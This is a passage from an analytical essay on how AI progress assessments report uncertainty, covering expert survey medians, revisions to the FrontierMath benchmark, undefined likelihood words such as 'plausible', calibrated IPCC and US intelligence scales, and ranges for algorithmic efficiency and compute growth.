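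The groups were much further apart on consequences, which matters to anyone using the 8% and 20% in a decision. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that the acceleration happened did not close the gap. Experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, whereas superforecasters were split on that and doubted that energy use could change so quickly either way.

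### What a median hides

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. With eight people it is the average of the fourth and fifth, and the other six can be almost anywhere. Here are two imaginary groups of eight experts, both with a median of 20%:

- 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23
- 2, 5, 10, 15, 25, 40, 60, 90

The first group agrees. In the second, two people consider the acceleration more likely than not and two consider it very unlikely. A government might treat 20% as a shared judgment for the first group, but for the second it would do better to ask the people at 90% and 2% to explain their estimates.

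A median from a small, divided group is also unstable. If the organisers of the second group had invited someone who answered 50% instead of the person who answered 2%, the median would have been 32.5%. METR acknowledges that some of its summary figures are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

In the larger panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. A reader who saw only the median would not know how widely the experts disagreed.

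### Did the FrontierMath forecast fail?

The Safety Report's estimate of an even chance of a 75% score on FrontierMath by 2030 came from the larger panel. Five months later, the United Nations panel reported a score of 88%. If the two figures refer to the same test, the median expert's forecast was more than four years too late.

Murphy and colleagues asked about the benchmark's first three tiers, and the UN figure covers the same tiers. The Safety Report calls the problems "undergraduate-level", but only the easiest tier, a quarter of the problems, is at the level of a very good undergraduate. Half of the problems require serious graduate training, and the last quarter require a specialist in the relevant field. An official who relied on the Safety Report would think that experts expected much less of AI than they did.

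But the problems had changed. In May 2026 Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June, less than three weeks before the UN report came out. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In the first three tiers, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5.

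The UN panel does not name a version, but its 88% almost certainly comes from the corrected one. GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record on the old version with only 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, even someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67% on the old version, apart from any chance matches with wrong answers in the key.

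The forecasters were asked about the old version. Under the question's rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems other than by adding a fourth tier, the institute will have AI models tested on the original April 2025 set, so the 88% does not strictly settle the forecast. Even a system that always gives the right answer might be unable to score 75% on the original set.

That would be a poor reason to say the forecasters were right. They were trying to predict how well AI would do hard mathematics, and they had no reason to suspect errors in the answer key. The corrected version measures what they had in mind, and AI has passed 75% on it long before 2030. On the even harder fourth tier, where a problem can take an expert weeks, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a best score of 100% on the corrected version.

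The errors partly excuse the forecasters' miss, because the score they started from understated AI's ability. The institute told them that the best model had scored 19% in April 2025. If a third of the problems were faulty and the model got none of those right, it had solved about 28% of the sound ones.

The forecasts for the end of 2025 are a cleaner test because everyone was still using the original problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 31%, and a quarter of the experts predicted 37.5% or more. In December OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which beat the central forecasts of at least three-quarters of the panel. But the typical expert had allowed a 25% chance of a score above about 41%, so the result was not a shock. Well over a year before the end of 2027, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, close to the 55% the median expert had predicted for that date.

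OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to most of it, so its models might have learned the answers. Epoch AI withholds some solutions for this reason. On the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On the fourth tier, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is little sign that access to the solutions explains the scores.

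The experts' forecasts for mathematics were therefore too cautious, modestly at first and by a large margin later. This does not show that the experts are too cautious about AI in general. Outcomes should exceed a good median forecast half the time, and a single benchmark is little more than one trial because its scores in successive years depend on one another. Judging the panel fairly would require its record on many unrelated questions. The Safety Report could have made the forecast easier to judge by giving its date. The experts answered in the summer of 2025, before several of the models that exceeded their forecast existed, and officials read the result in February 2026 as though it were current.

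### Experiments on false balance

If officials are told only that some experts think one thing and others another, they may assume the two groups are about the same size. Psychologists have studied a related problem in journalism called false balance, where two sides get equal space even though the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one.

In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested whether people still misjudge expert consensus when they are told how many experts are on each side. He used economic questions that the University of Chicago had put to a panel of leading economists, who nearly all agreed on some questions and were divided on others. One group of participants saw a complete count of how many economists were on each side. Another saw the same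 count together with a comment from one economist on each side.

The second group had all the information the first had, yet it judged the level of agreement less accurately. Its members saw less difference between the questions on which economists agreed and those on which they did not, and they perceived less agreement overall. On the questions with a strong consensus, they were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Evidently, a pair of opposing comments can make readers perceive less agreement even when they also have a table of the numbers.

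Other experiments have found similar effects. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke (2013) randomly assigned more than 300 people to read different news articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read a "balanced" article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided. In experiments on climate change, Megan Imundo and David Rapp (2022) found that stating where the weight of evidence lay could reduce the effect of false balance. So numbers and summaries help, though Koehler's results suggest that they do not eliminate the effect.

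These findings apply only in part to the pace of AI. The experiments were mostly about questions on which experts nearly agree, but experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, so giving space to both fast and gradual progress is not false balance in the usual sense. The participants were also not civil servants, who may read more carefully but may also have only five minutes for the summary. Readers of AI assessments probably also remember two opposing voices better than the numbers. If writers add a survey result below "some expect ... yet others think", readers may still picture two equal camps with nobody in between. It would be safer to begin with the spread of opinion and then give the reasons of people at different points along it.

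### The case against counting heads

The best argument for writing "some experts" is that an exact figure from a bad sample can mislead readers more than a vague phrase. A figure such as "25%" looks like a measurement even when it comes from eight people. There is also no agreed list of AI experts from which to draw a proper sample. A survey's organiser has to decide whether to include economists, policy researchers, or engineers who have never published a paper, and each choice could change the result.

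Even a careful survey may not represent the group it samples. Murphy and colleagues drew up an invitation list of about 4,000 people, and around 7% of them completed at least one survey. Participants differed from those invited in ways that could affect AI forecasts. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the risks of advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited.

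The researchers corrected for both differences by weighting the answers, and their main results hardly changed. This is reassuring, but weighting can correct only for traits that somebody has measured. If researchers who think forecasting AI is a waste of time also ignore invitations to forecast it, adjusting for age or employer will not correct for their absence.

A headcount of experts also isn't evidence about AI. Experts read the same papers and graphs, so a hundred of them may provide far fewer than a hundred independent judgments. The minority may also be right. A minister who went with the majority in 2025 would have discounted the quarter of experts whose central forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 90% or more, and those experts turned out to be the closest.

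Summaries add a further risk, as a dispute in February 2026 shows. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that superforecasters were the group most optimistic that AI would soon overtake the best human forecasters. Good Judgment, the company that had supplied the superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report told a very different story. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, so it is not neutral. But when the people in a group object to a summary of their views, it is still worth reading what they wrote.

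All this is a good argument against printing a percentage on its own. It is a much weaker argument for "some experts", because a reader cannot allow for a bias in a sample that nobody describes. The OECD at least names the nine people it interviewed. Space is not much of an excuse either. The Safety Report's passage on the pilot could have read:

Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, who are not representative of the field, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would make six years of progress in two years before 2029. Ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate would rise to 18%, while the first group's would barely change.

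This version is about as long as the original. It still omits the reasons and the stakes, but a reader would know how small the groups were, whose estimate the 18% was, and which development to watch for.

Better survey data is also becoming available. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its larger panel about AI research automation (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*), so future assessments need not depend on 18 people for the dispute that matters most to fast progress. In 2026 it also repeated a question from the first survey about AI's impact on society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Asking the same people again is the most direct way to find out what evidence changes their minds, because the organisers can see whose views changed after a year of new results and ask them why.

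## The words plausible, could and likely

Expert surveys produce numbers, but the summaries officials read mostly use words. In the executive summary of the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". Neither "plausible" nor "could" has a fixed meaning, so the words give an official little help in judging how seriously to take a dramatic acceleration.

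### Three claims that sound alike

A writer who calls an outcome plausible might mean any of these:

- It is possible, because nothing in logic or physics prevents it.
- Nobody can rule it out on present evidence.
- It has a meaningful probability, high enough that a government should plan for it.

An official learns almost nothing from being told that an outcome is possible, because very unlikely outcomes are possible too. Saying that nobody can rule out an outcome describes the evidence, and this is easier to say when the evidence is worse. Someone who has never looked inside a locked shed can't rule out that it contains a car, but they may be able to after looking through the window, even though the contents haven't changed. The true chance of an outcome that nobody can rule out might be 0.1% or 60%.

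Whether a probability is meaningful also depends on what is at stake. A 2% chance of a crash would be enough to ground an airline, even though few people would carry an umbrella for the same chance of rain.

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the work, recalled in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

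### What "plausible" means in the AI assessments

The meaning of "plausible" is clearest in the OECD paper, where Hobbs and colleagues write that the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios" and conclude that all of them are plausible. So "plausible" here means that nobody can rule the outcome out. The paper applies the word even to superintelligence, AI that exceeds the most capable humans at most or all tasks, which it introduces as one of its "speculative potential variants" and later includes among the outcomes plausible by 2030.

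When interviewers asked the experts what they expected in 2030, they described levels of performance that matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. Only some of them called a halt plausible, and only some said it was plausible that AI would match or surpass humans. An official who reads that all four scenarios are plausible would not learn that the experts' expectations were concentrated in the middle two.

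In the UK scenarios, "plausible" has more to do with whether the parts of a future fit together than with how probable it is. For the original 2023 set, GO-Science combined the extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways and removed the "implausible or incoherent combinations", which left 13. GO-Science also lists "possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures" separately but doesn't define them in that passage. The futurist Joseph Voros popularised a version of this scheme in which a possible future might happen given knowledge that nobody has yet, a plausible one could happen given current knowledge, and a probable one is likely to happen on current trends. Officials without training in foresight are unlikely to know these distinctions.

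GO-Science states that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is "outside the scope" of its work, but its key findings contain some likelihood judgments. It writes that AI systems "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". But in one of its five scenarios, Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. If GO-Science expects concentration, it presumably considers that scenario less likely than not, and saying so next to the scenario would have been more helpful.

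Bengio and colleagues use "plausible" less consistently. In their summary, they apply it to both a plateau and dramatic acceleration. They adopt the OECD scenarios and report "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely", which suggests they mean only that nobody can rule the outcomes out. A plateau is plausible in this sense, even though they write in their introduction that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". The stronger sense may fit dramatic acceleration, since the forecasters in the METR pilot gave median chances of 8% and 20% for one version of it.

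### Does any of the four define its likelihood words?

None of the four documents defines its likelihood words numerically in its summary or its account of its methods. The Safety Report's glossary defines "probabilistic" and "risk", but not "plausible" or "likely".

"Likely" covers very different degrees of certainty. Bengio and colleagues write that energy bottlenecks "will likely not prevent compute scaling" before 2030, a forecast that could turn out wrong. They also write that safety measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents", which is close to certain, since they describe many incidents that have already happened.

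The United Nations panel varies its wording even for a measured trend. It writes in its opening chapter that "empirical measurements show accelerating AI capabilities", in the executive summary that progress is "in some areas accelerating", and in the chapter on AI science that improvement is "potentially accelerating". The last phrase appears right above a chart in which the rate nearly doubles. Separate groups of authors probably drafted these passages. An agreed scale would have given an editor a reason to ask which of the three the panel meant.

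### Two calibrated scales

Calibrated wording gives words such as "likely" fixed definitions. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the best-known scale, for the scientists who write the IPCC's assessments. The US intelligence agencies have their own scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the common analytic standards they adopted after their mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. The numbers below come from the directive's 2015 version.

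| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

US intelligence analysts would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but climate scientists using the IPCC's scale would call it only "about as likely as not". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas the US ranges meet only at their edges. Readers therefore need to know which scale a writer is using.

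The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high). Confidence differs from probability. Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone guessing whether an unfamiliar party will win a foreign election might also say 50%, but with very low confidence. A good argument or a new poll could easily change the second estimate. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

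### How readers interpret the words

Definitions help only if readers use them. The psychologist David Budescu, with Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, tested whether readers do so in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probability each conveyed. Some had no guide, some had the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw a numerical range printed next to the probability term.

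Readers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" something more probable, even when they had the table defining the terms. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the official meanings. Interpretations also varied with readers' views on climate change, so people with different politics understood the same sentence differently.

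Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). Readers again interpreted the terms as probabilities too close to 50%, and they again understood the intended probabilities better when the numbers were in the sentence than when they were in a separate table.

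Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found something similar for the US intelligence scale in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), an online experiment with 924 participants. When the text gave no definitions, 32% of interpretations on average matched the official range. With the range in brackets after each word, 66% did. Definitions made little difference when readers had to click to open a table or move the mouse over the word to see them.

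These results suggest that adding a scale to the glossary of an AI assessment would achieve little, and that the numbers need to be in the sentence itself. Even with the numbers there, about a third of interpretations fell outside the official range. The participants were mostly members of the public, and officials who use a scale every week may do better. But unlike the words in these experiments, "plausible" has no official meaning in the AI assessments, so readers can only use their own.

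### Why "could" is a strong word

Research on the closely related word "can" suggests that "could" is less cautious than it looks. *Can > Will* (2013), by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková, examines how people use and understand statements about what can happen. When people who have seen a range of outcomes complete a sentence such as "the battery can last ... hours", they tend to choose a value at the very top of the range, which is usually rare. However, people who read such a statement tend to think that the outcome is quite probable.

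Teigen, Filkuková and Sigrid Møyner Hohle found the same pattern for climate change in *It Can Become 5 °C Warmer* (2018). In five experiments with graphs and statements based on climate projections, participants again used "can" for the highest values, whatever their actual probability, and believed that outcomes described this way had a substantial chance of happening.

"Could" is somewhat weaker than "can", so the effect may be smaller in the AI assessments. But the assessments also use "could" to mark the ends of a range. When Bengio and colleagues write that training compute "could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits", they are reporting how far growth could go before it meets a physical barrier. An official may well think they expect 125-fold growth.

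### Rewriting "could accelerate dramatically"

Nobody can attach a probability to "accelerate dramatically" without first defining it. For this example, suppose that it means three times the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, or a gain of at least 46 points in some twelve-month period before the end of 2030. With the IPCC's terms, the authors of an assessment could then write any of the following:

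| Sentence | What it commits the authors to |
|---|---|
| A dramatic acceleration is unlikely (0–33%). | The chance is at most about one in three. There is no minimum, so the sentence fits a belief of 30% or 0.1%. |
| A dramatic acceleration is about as likely as not (33–66%). | The chance is at least about one in three, so a government that prepares only for slower progress is taking a large gamble. |
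| We cannot rule out a dramatic acceleration, but the evidence is limited and agreement is low, so we assign no likelihood. | There is no commitment on probability. The authors do commit themselves to a description of the research, which a critic could show to be wrong. |

The last sentence is probably closest to the Safety Report's intended meaning. It gives no more information about the odds than the original, but it makes that clear, so an official would not mistake a gap in the evidence for a forecast.

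The IPCC's scale has no good term for a chance of, say, 10 to 30%, which is low but far too high to ignore. "Unlikely" is accurate but sounds dismissive. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1999), Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a patient should try a treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when its success was "quite uncertain", even though people took both phrases to mean roughly the same probability. Readers are likewise more inclined to act on something called "plausible" than on something called "unlikely", even if both words stand for 20%. For a chance in that range, it would be better to print "10 to 30%" without an adjective.

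Calibrated wording also lets readers check a panel's record, which they can't do when the panel only calls developments plausible. A dramatic acceleration would not prove that "unlikely" was wrong, since unlikely things happen. But on the IPCC's scale, at least 20 of 30 developments called likely should happen, so if only 12 did, the panel's judgment would be poor.

### Is AI too uncertain for calibrated words?

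The main objection to using such a scale for AI is that the forecasts aren't precise enough, so a label like "unlikely (0–33%)" would present a guess as a measurement. Climate scientists can run physical models thousands of times and count the results, but nobody has a comparable model of AI progress, and the experts' forecasts for FrontierMath proved badly wrong within a year. Hobbs and colleagues write that it is difficult to "assign likelihoods to these scenarios". GO-Science goes further and argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

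The IPCC's confidence scale exists partly for this situation. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for sea level rise by 2100 if emissions are very high. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", and labelled this low confidence because scientists understand too little about how ice sheets behave. This tells a coastal planner what scientists expect, what worse outcome they can't exclude and why they are unsure, none of which the word "plausible" conveys on its own.

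Likelihood terms don't require a physical model. In a passage of the IPCC's 2013 report reproduced by the non-profit GreenFacts, the scientists explain that they may base such terms on "elicitation of expert views", which is what the surveys of AI forecasters provide. In *The Near-Term Impact of AI on the Cyber Threat* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, and it published the scale that defines the phrase. Two years of cyber attacks are easier to forecast than AI capabilities in 2030, but the example shows that a likelihood scale can be used in assessments of AI.

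Readers may take "low confidence" to mean "improbable". Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise writers to attach a likelihood normally only when their confidence is high, and to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. The pace of AI progress is surely a major concern, but a writing group that followed this guidance strictly would often give no likelihood.

Still, the objection is weaker than it looks, because the AI assessments already contain likelihood judgments. Saying that energy shortages "will likely not" hold back AI before 2030 means putting the chance that they won't above one half. To add a numerical range, the writers would only have to decide what they meant by "likely", which requires no further knowledge of AI. It is harder to choose a term when members of a writing group disagree about the probability, as they may. If some privately put the chance of a dramatic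 acceleration at 2% and others at 60%, no single term on either scale would be honest, and the group would have to publish the spread.

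## Ranges without a central estimate

When experts disagree about a quantity, writers can publish the spread as a range. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues do this for algorithmic efficiency, the performance that developers get from a given amount of compute. The key points of their section on 2030 include a projection that developers will use compute "two to six times more efficiently each year", but no central estimate, meaning the single value, such as a median, that they consider most representative of the range. Officials who read only the key points don't learn whether to plan for 2, 3 or 6, or how likely the rate is to fall outside the range.

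### Four things a range can mean

Suppose a town is deciding how high to build a flood wall, and a report puts the highest flood of the next 50 years at 2 to 6 metres. The engineers could mean any of these:

| What "2 to 6 metres" is | What it means for a 6-metre wall |
|---|---|
| A 90% confidence interval, calculated from data | There is roughly a 5% chance that water comes over the top, if the model behind the calculation is right. |
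| The spread between studies, from the lowest best estimate to the highest | Nobody has stated the chance of failure. Each study has its own margin of error, so the flood could exceed 6 metres even if the highest study is sound. |
| The spread between experts, such as the middle half of their forecasts | A quarter of the experts expect a flood higher than the wall. |
| The outer limits of what is possible | The wall cannot fail, and a lower one might do. |

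The right height for the wall depends on which of the four cases is true. If 6 metres is the physical limit, the town only has to decide whether to save money by building lower. If a quarter of the experts expect more than 6 metres, the town should consider a wall of 7 or 8 metres.

Readers also need to know a confidence interval's percentage. The true value should fall outside a 90% interval about one time in ten, but outside the IPCC's "likely" range as often as one time in three.

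### Sixteen-fold or 1,300-fold

Bengio and colleagues present the range of 2 to 6 in three ways. It is a projection in the key points and a description of the past in the main text, where they write that efficiency "has improved roughly 2-6x per year". Near the end of the section, under challenges for policymakers, they write that studies suggest about 3x a year but cannot rule out rates from 2 to 6. Only this last version gives a central estimate or indicates what kind of range it is.

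The middle of the range matters because the rate compounds. The table shows four years of progress, roughly from the report's publication to the start of 2030. Its last column gives the cost of the compute needed to match a training run that costs $500 million today, if chip prices stay the same.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after four years | Cost of matching a $500 million run |
|---|---|---|
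| 2x | 16x | $31 million |
| 3x | 81x | $6 million |
| 6x | 1,296x | $390,000 |

The range is threefold for a single year but compounds to 81-fold after four. At the low end, only a well-funded company could afford to reproduce today's best models in 2030, while at the high end a university department could. A government that regulates only models above a certain amount of training compute would have to lower its threshold much faster at the high end.

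These figures assume a constant but unknown rate. The main text could also mean that the rate varies, with gains of 2x in some years and 6x in others. Fast and slow years would then partly cancel out. If each year's rate independently followed a lognormal distribution with a 95% chance of falling between 2x and 6x, the four-year gain would probably be between 48x and 432x. An official would need to know which meaning was intended before calculating the four-year gain.

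The section also gives a four-year figure that doesn't match the annual rates. Bengio and colleagues write that if progress continues "at the upper bound of current estimates", models could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Over four years, that is a gain of only about 1.8x to 3.2x a year. At 6x a year, developers would reach a 100-fold gain in just over two and a half years. The 10- to 100-fold range is close to what the central rate of 3x implies, but officials would take it as the extreme case. Bengio and colleagues may have allowed for a slowdown or meant a different starting date, but they don't explain the figure.

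### The middle was the steadiest number

The range comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the performance, size and training data of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They used it to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given performance had fallen, and reported the results as halving times. The last column below converts these into yearly gains.

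| Version | Halving time | Interval | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2024 | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months (95%) | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Published paper, preferred model | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 months (90%) | 3.9x (2.1x to 12x) |
| Published paper, abstract | about 8 months | about 2 to 22 months (90%) | 2.8x (1.5x to 64x) |

The Safety Report cites the published paper, but the report's range of 2 to 6 matches the interval in the preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Epoch AI's web summary, also titled *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives nearly the same interval as the preprint, so the older figures were easy to find. The wide interval in the abstract comes from combining many versions of the statistical model. Its confidence level is unclear, because the body of the paper labels a very similar interval 95%. Ho and colleagues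 are sceptical of the very fast rates at the top of the interval, but published them for transparency.

The central estimate stayed between 2.7x and 3.9x throughout, while the top of the range moved from 6x to 64x. The Safety Report's key points therefore included the top of the range, the least stable number, but omitted the central estimate, which was the most stable. Adding the words "most likely about three" to the key point would have supplied it. Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, was in the Safety Report's writing group, so the other writers could have consulted him.

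The range has two further limits for planning. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, not later improvements such as prompting a model to reason step by step. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after pretraining, so a rate above 6x for methods as a whole would not contradict the study. In the other direction, Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that developers can use modern methods to make extremely small models perform like much larger ones, which is a reason to doubt the $390,000 in the table above.

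### When studies measure different things

More recent research adds a spread between studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares four estimates of efficiency progress. Converted to yearly gains, they are:

- 3.2x, from the falling price of using open models that reach a fixed score on a science test (90% interval 1.5x to 6.75x)
- 2.7x, from the preprint by Ho and colleagues
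- 2.5x, from image recognition
- 1.1x, from improvements that help equally at any scale of training

The last estimate is low because it leaves out most of the gains. Its source, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attributes most progress to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. At the scale of leading models in 2023, total gains were about 3,360x, compared with the 22,000x implied by Ho and colleagues' trend. In very small training runs, the gains may have been only 20x. Part of the spread therefore reflects real differences between large and small developers, which more data will not remove.

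Other estimates are far higher. The online post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate ten times the top of the Safety Report's range. This rate concerns how quickly later developers can match an existing capability, and its author accepts that leaving out proprietary models with poor compute data is a weakness. Listing only the lowest and highest published figures would give an accurate but almost useless range of 1.1x to 60x.

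Tadepalli instead explains what each study measured and states the weight given to each, so critics can see and dispute the weights. The most relevant study gets half the weight, and the others share the rest equally. This gives a central estimate of 2.5x a year and a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x.

Where the efficiency rate falls within the range also matters to the dispute between fast and gradual progress. Tadepalli models a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI research automation keeps speeding up progress even with no additional chips or researchers. Efficiency matters because each improvement lets the same chips run more automated researchers. In simulations that drew each uncertain input from its range, an explosion occurred in none of the cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns that these shares are not probabilities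 of a real explosion. Still, someone who thinks 2x is about right and someone who favors 6x could accept the same range and have very different expectations for the next few years.

### Training compute: 125-fold or 3,000-fold?

The Safety Report gives two figures for growth in training compute by 2030, 125-fold in the key points and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. An official could also mistake these for the ends of a range.

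The figures probably differ because they cover different periods, since they correspond to three and five years of growth at 5x a year. The period from the report's publication to the end of 2030 is about five years. Counting from publication to the start of 2030 gives a little over 500-fold growth, which matches neither figure. A 125-fold increase by the start of 2030 requires counting from January 2027, almost a year after publication.

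The stated conditions don't explain the difference. Bengio and colleagues don't expect chips or energy to stop growth at current rates before 2030, so 3,000-fold growth wouldn't necessarily hit hard limits that 125-fold growth would avoid. Their technical supplement also mentions 10,000-fold growth, but from a different baseline, the 2023 model GPT-4.

Training costs might explain the lower figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that these costs are rising 3.5x a year. At that rate, a $500 million run would cost about $21 billion after three years and $260 billion after five, and few investors would pay $260 billion. If cost was the reason for the lower figure, the key point should name investment as a condition, but it doesn't. The key points also cite no source for the 125-fold figure, so this explanation is a guess.

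In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing 5x a year. At that rate, it would grow about 160-fold from then to the start of 2030 and about 800-fold to the end of that year. Writing "by the end of 2030" would remove this fivefold ambiguity, which comes only from the wording of the date.

### The IPCC drops a best estimate and restores it

Climate scientists have deliberately left out a central estimate for climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 2007 the IPCC put it at 2 to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C. In 2013 it widened the range to 1.5 to 4.5°C and gave no best estimate, citing in a footnote a "lack of agreement on values across assessed lines of evidence and studies".

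The disagreement was between climate models, which gave an average of a little over 3°C, and several new studies based on the warming and heat uptake measured since the nineteenth century, which gave about 2°C. The IPCC could not tell which method was misleading, and neither method supported a compromise of 2.5°C.

The IPCC's 2013 report described its range as "likely", a term the IPCC defines, and rated values below 1°C extremely unlikely and values above 6°C very unlikely. A planner could therefore estimate the risk at both extremes without a central estimate. The Safety Report's key point on efficiency has no such likelihood labels.

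Leaving out a central estimate also let others propose their own, with no IPCC figure to compare it against. In 2014 Nicholas Lewis and Marcel Crok argued in a report for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group sceptical of climate policy, that the IPCC had buried good news. They considered the studies of measured warming better than the others and thought the best estimate should have been well below 3°C.

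In 2021 the IPCC restored a best estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. By then researchers had largely worked out why the methods disagreed. The oceans had warmed in an uneven pattern that temporarily held back some of the warming, so studies of the historical record tended to give low estimates. Scientists also understood clouds better. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined the separate lines of evidence in a single statistical analysis, which strongly influenced the IPCC's assessment.

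The answer took eight years to reach, and it was the midpoint of the 2013 range. A reader who guessed it in 2013 would have been right only by luck. For AI, the equivalent work would be to find out why studies of efficiency disagree, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* begins to do.

### Fifty-nine centimetres

An earlier IPCC range caused more trouble. In 2007 the panel projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The range covered six emissions scenarios but left out the chance that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would start flowing into the sea much faster, which could add substantially to the rise. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models could not reproduce this, and the scientists did not agree on how to estimate its contribution.

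In the heading of its table, the IPCC described the range as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", and it explained in the text that it could give neither a best estimate nor an upper bound. But the top of the range had fallen from 88 centimetres in 2001 to 59 centimetres. Some newspapers reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast, and many readers took 59 centimetres as the most the sea could rise. Within weeks, Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, had to explain that this figure was not the worst case.

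Later that year, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's wish for agreement had led it to play down what scientists understood least. Some governments sought other estimates. A Dutch government committee planning coastal defences commissioned its own and in 2008 advised preparing for a sea level rise of 65 to 130 centimetres by 2100, including the sinking of the land. When the IPCC included faster ice flow in 2013, its likely range for the highest emissions extended to 98 centimetres.

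The numbers were fine for what they covered, but people repeat "18 to 59" without the heading, and the bare range doesn't show whether anything was left out. The Safety Report's "two to six times" has the same weakness. It leaves out progress after pretraining, and unlike the IPCC, the report doesn't mention the omission where it gives the range.

### Do ranges cost trust?

Writers sometimes avoid ranges because they fear readers will think the experts don't know what they are doing. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

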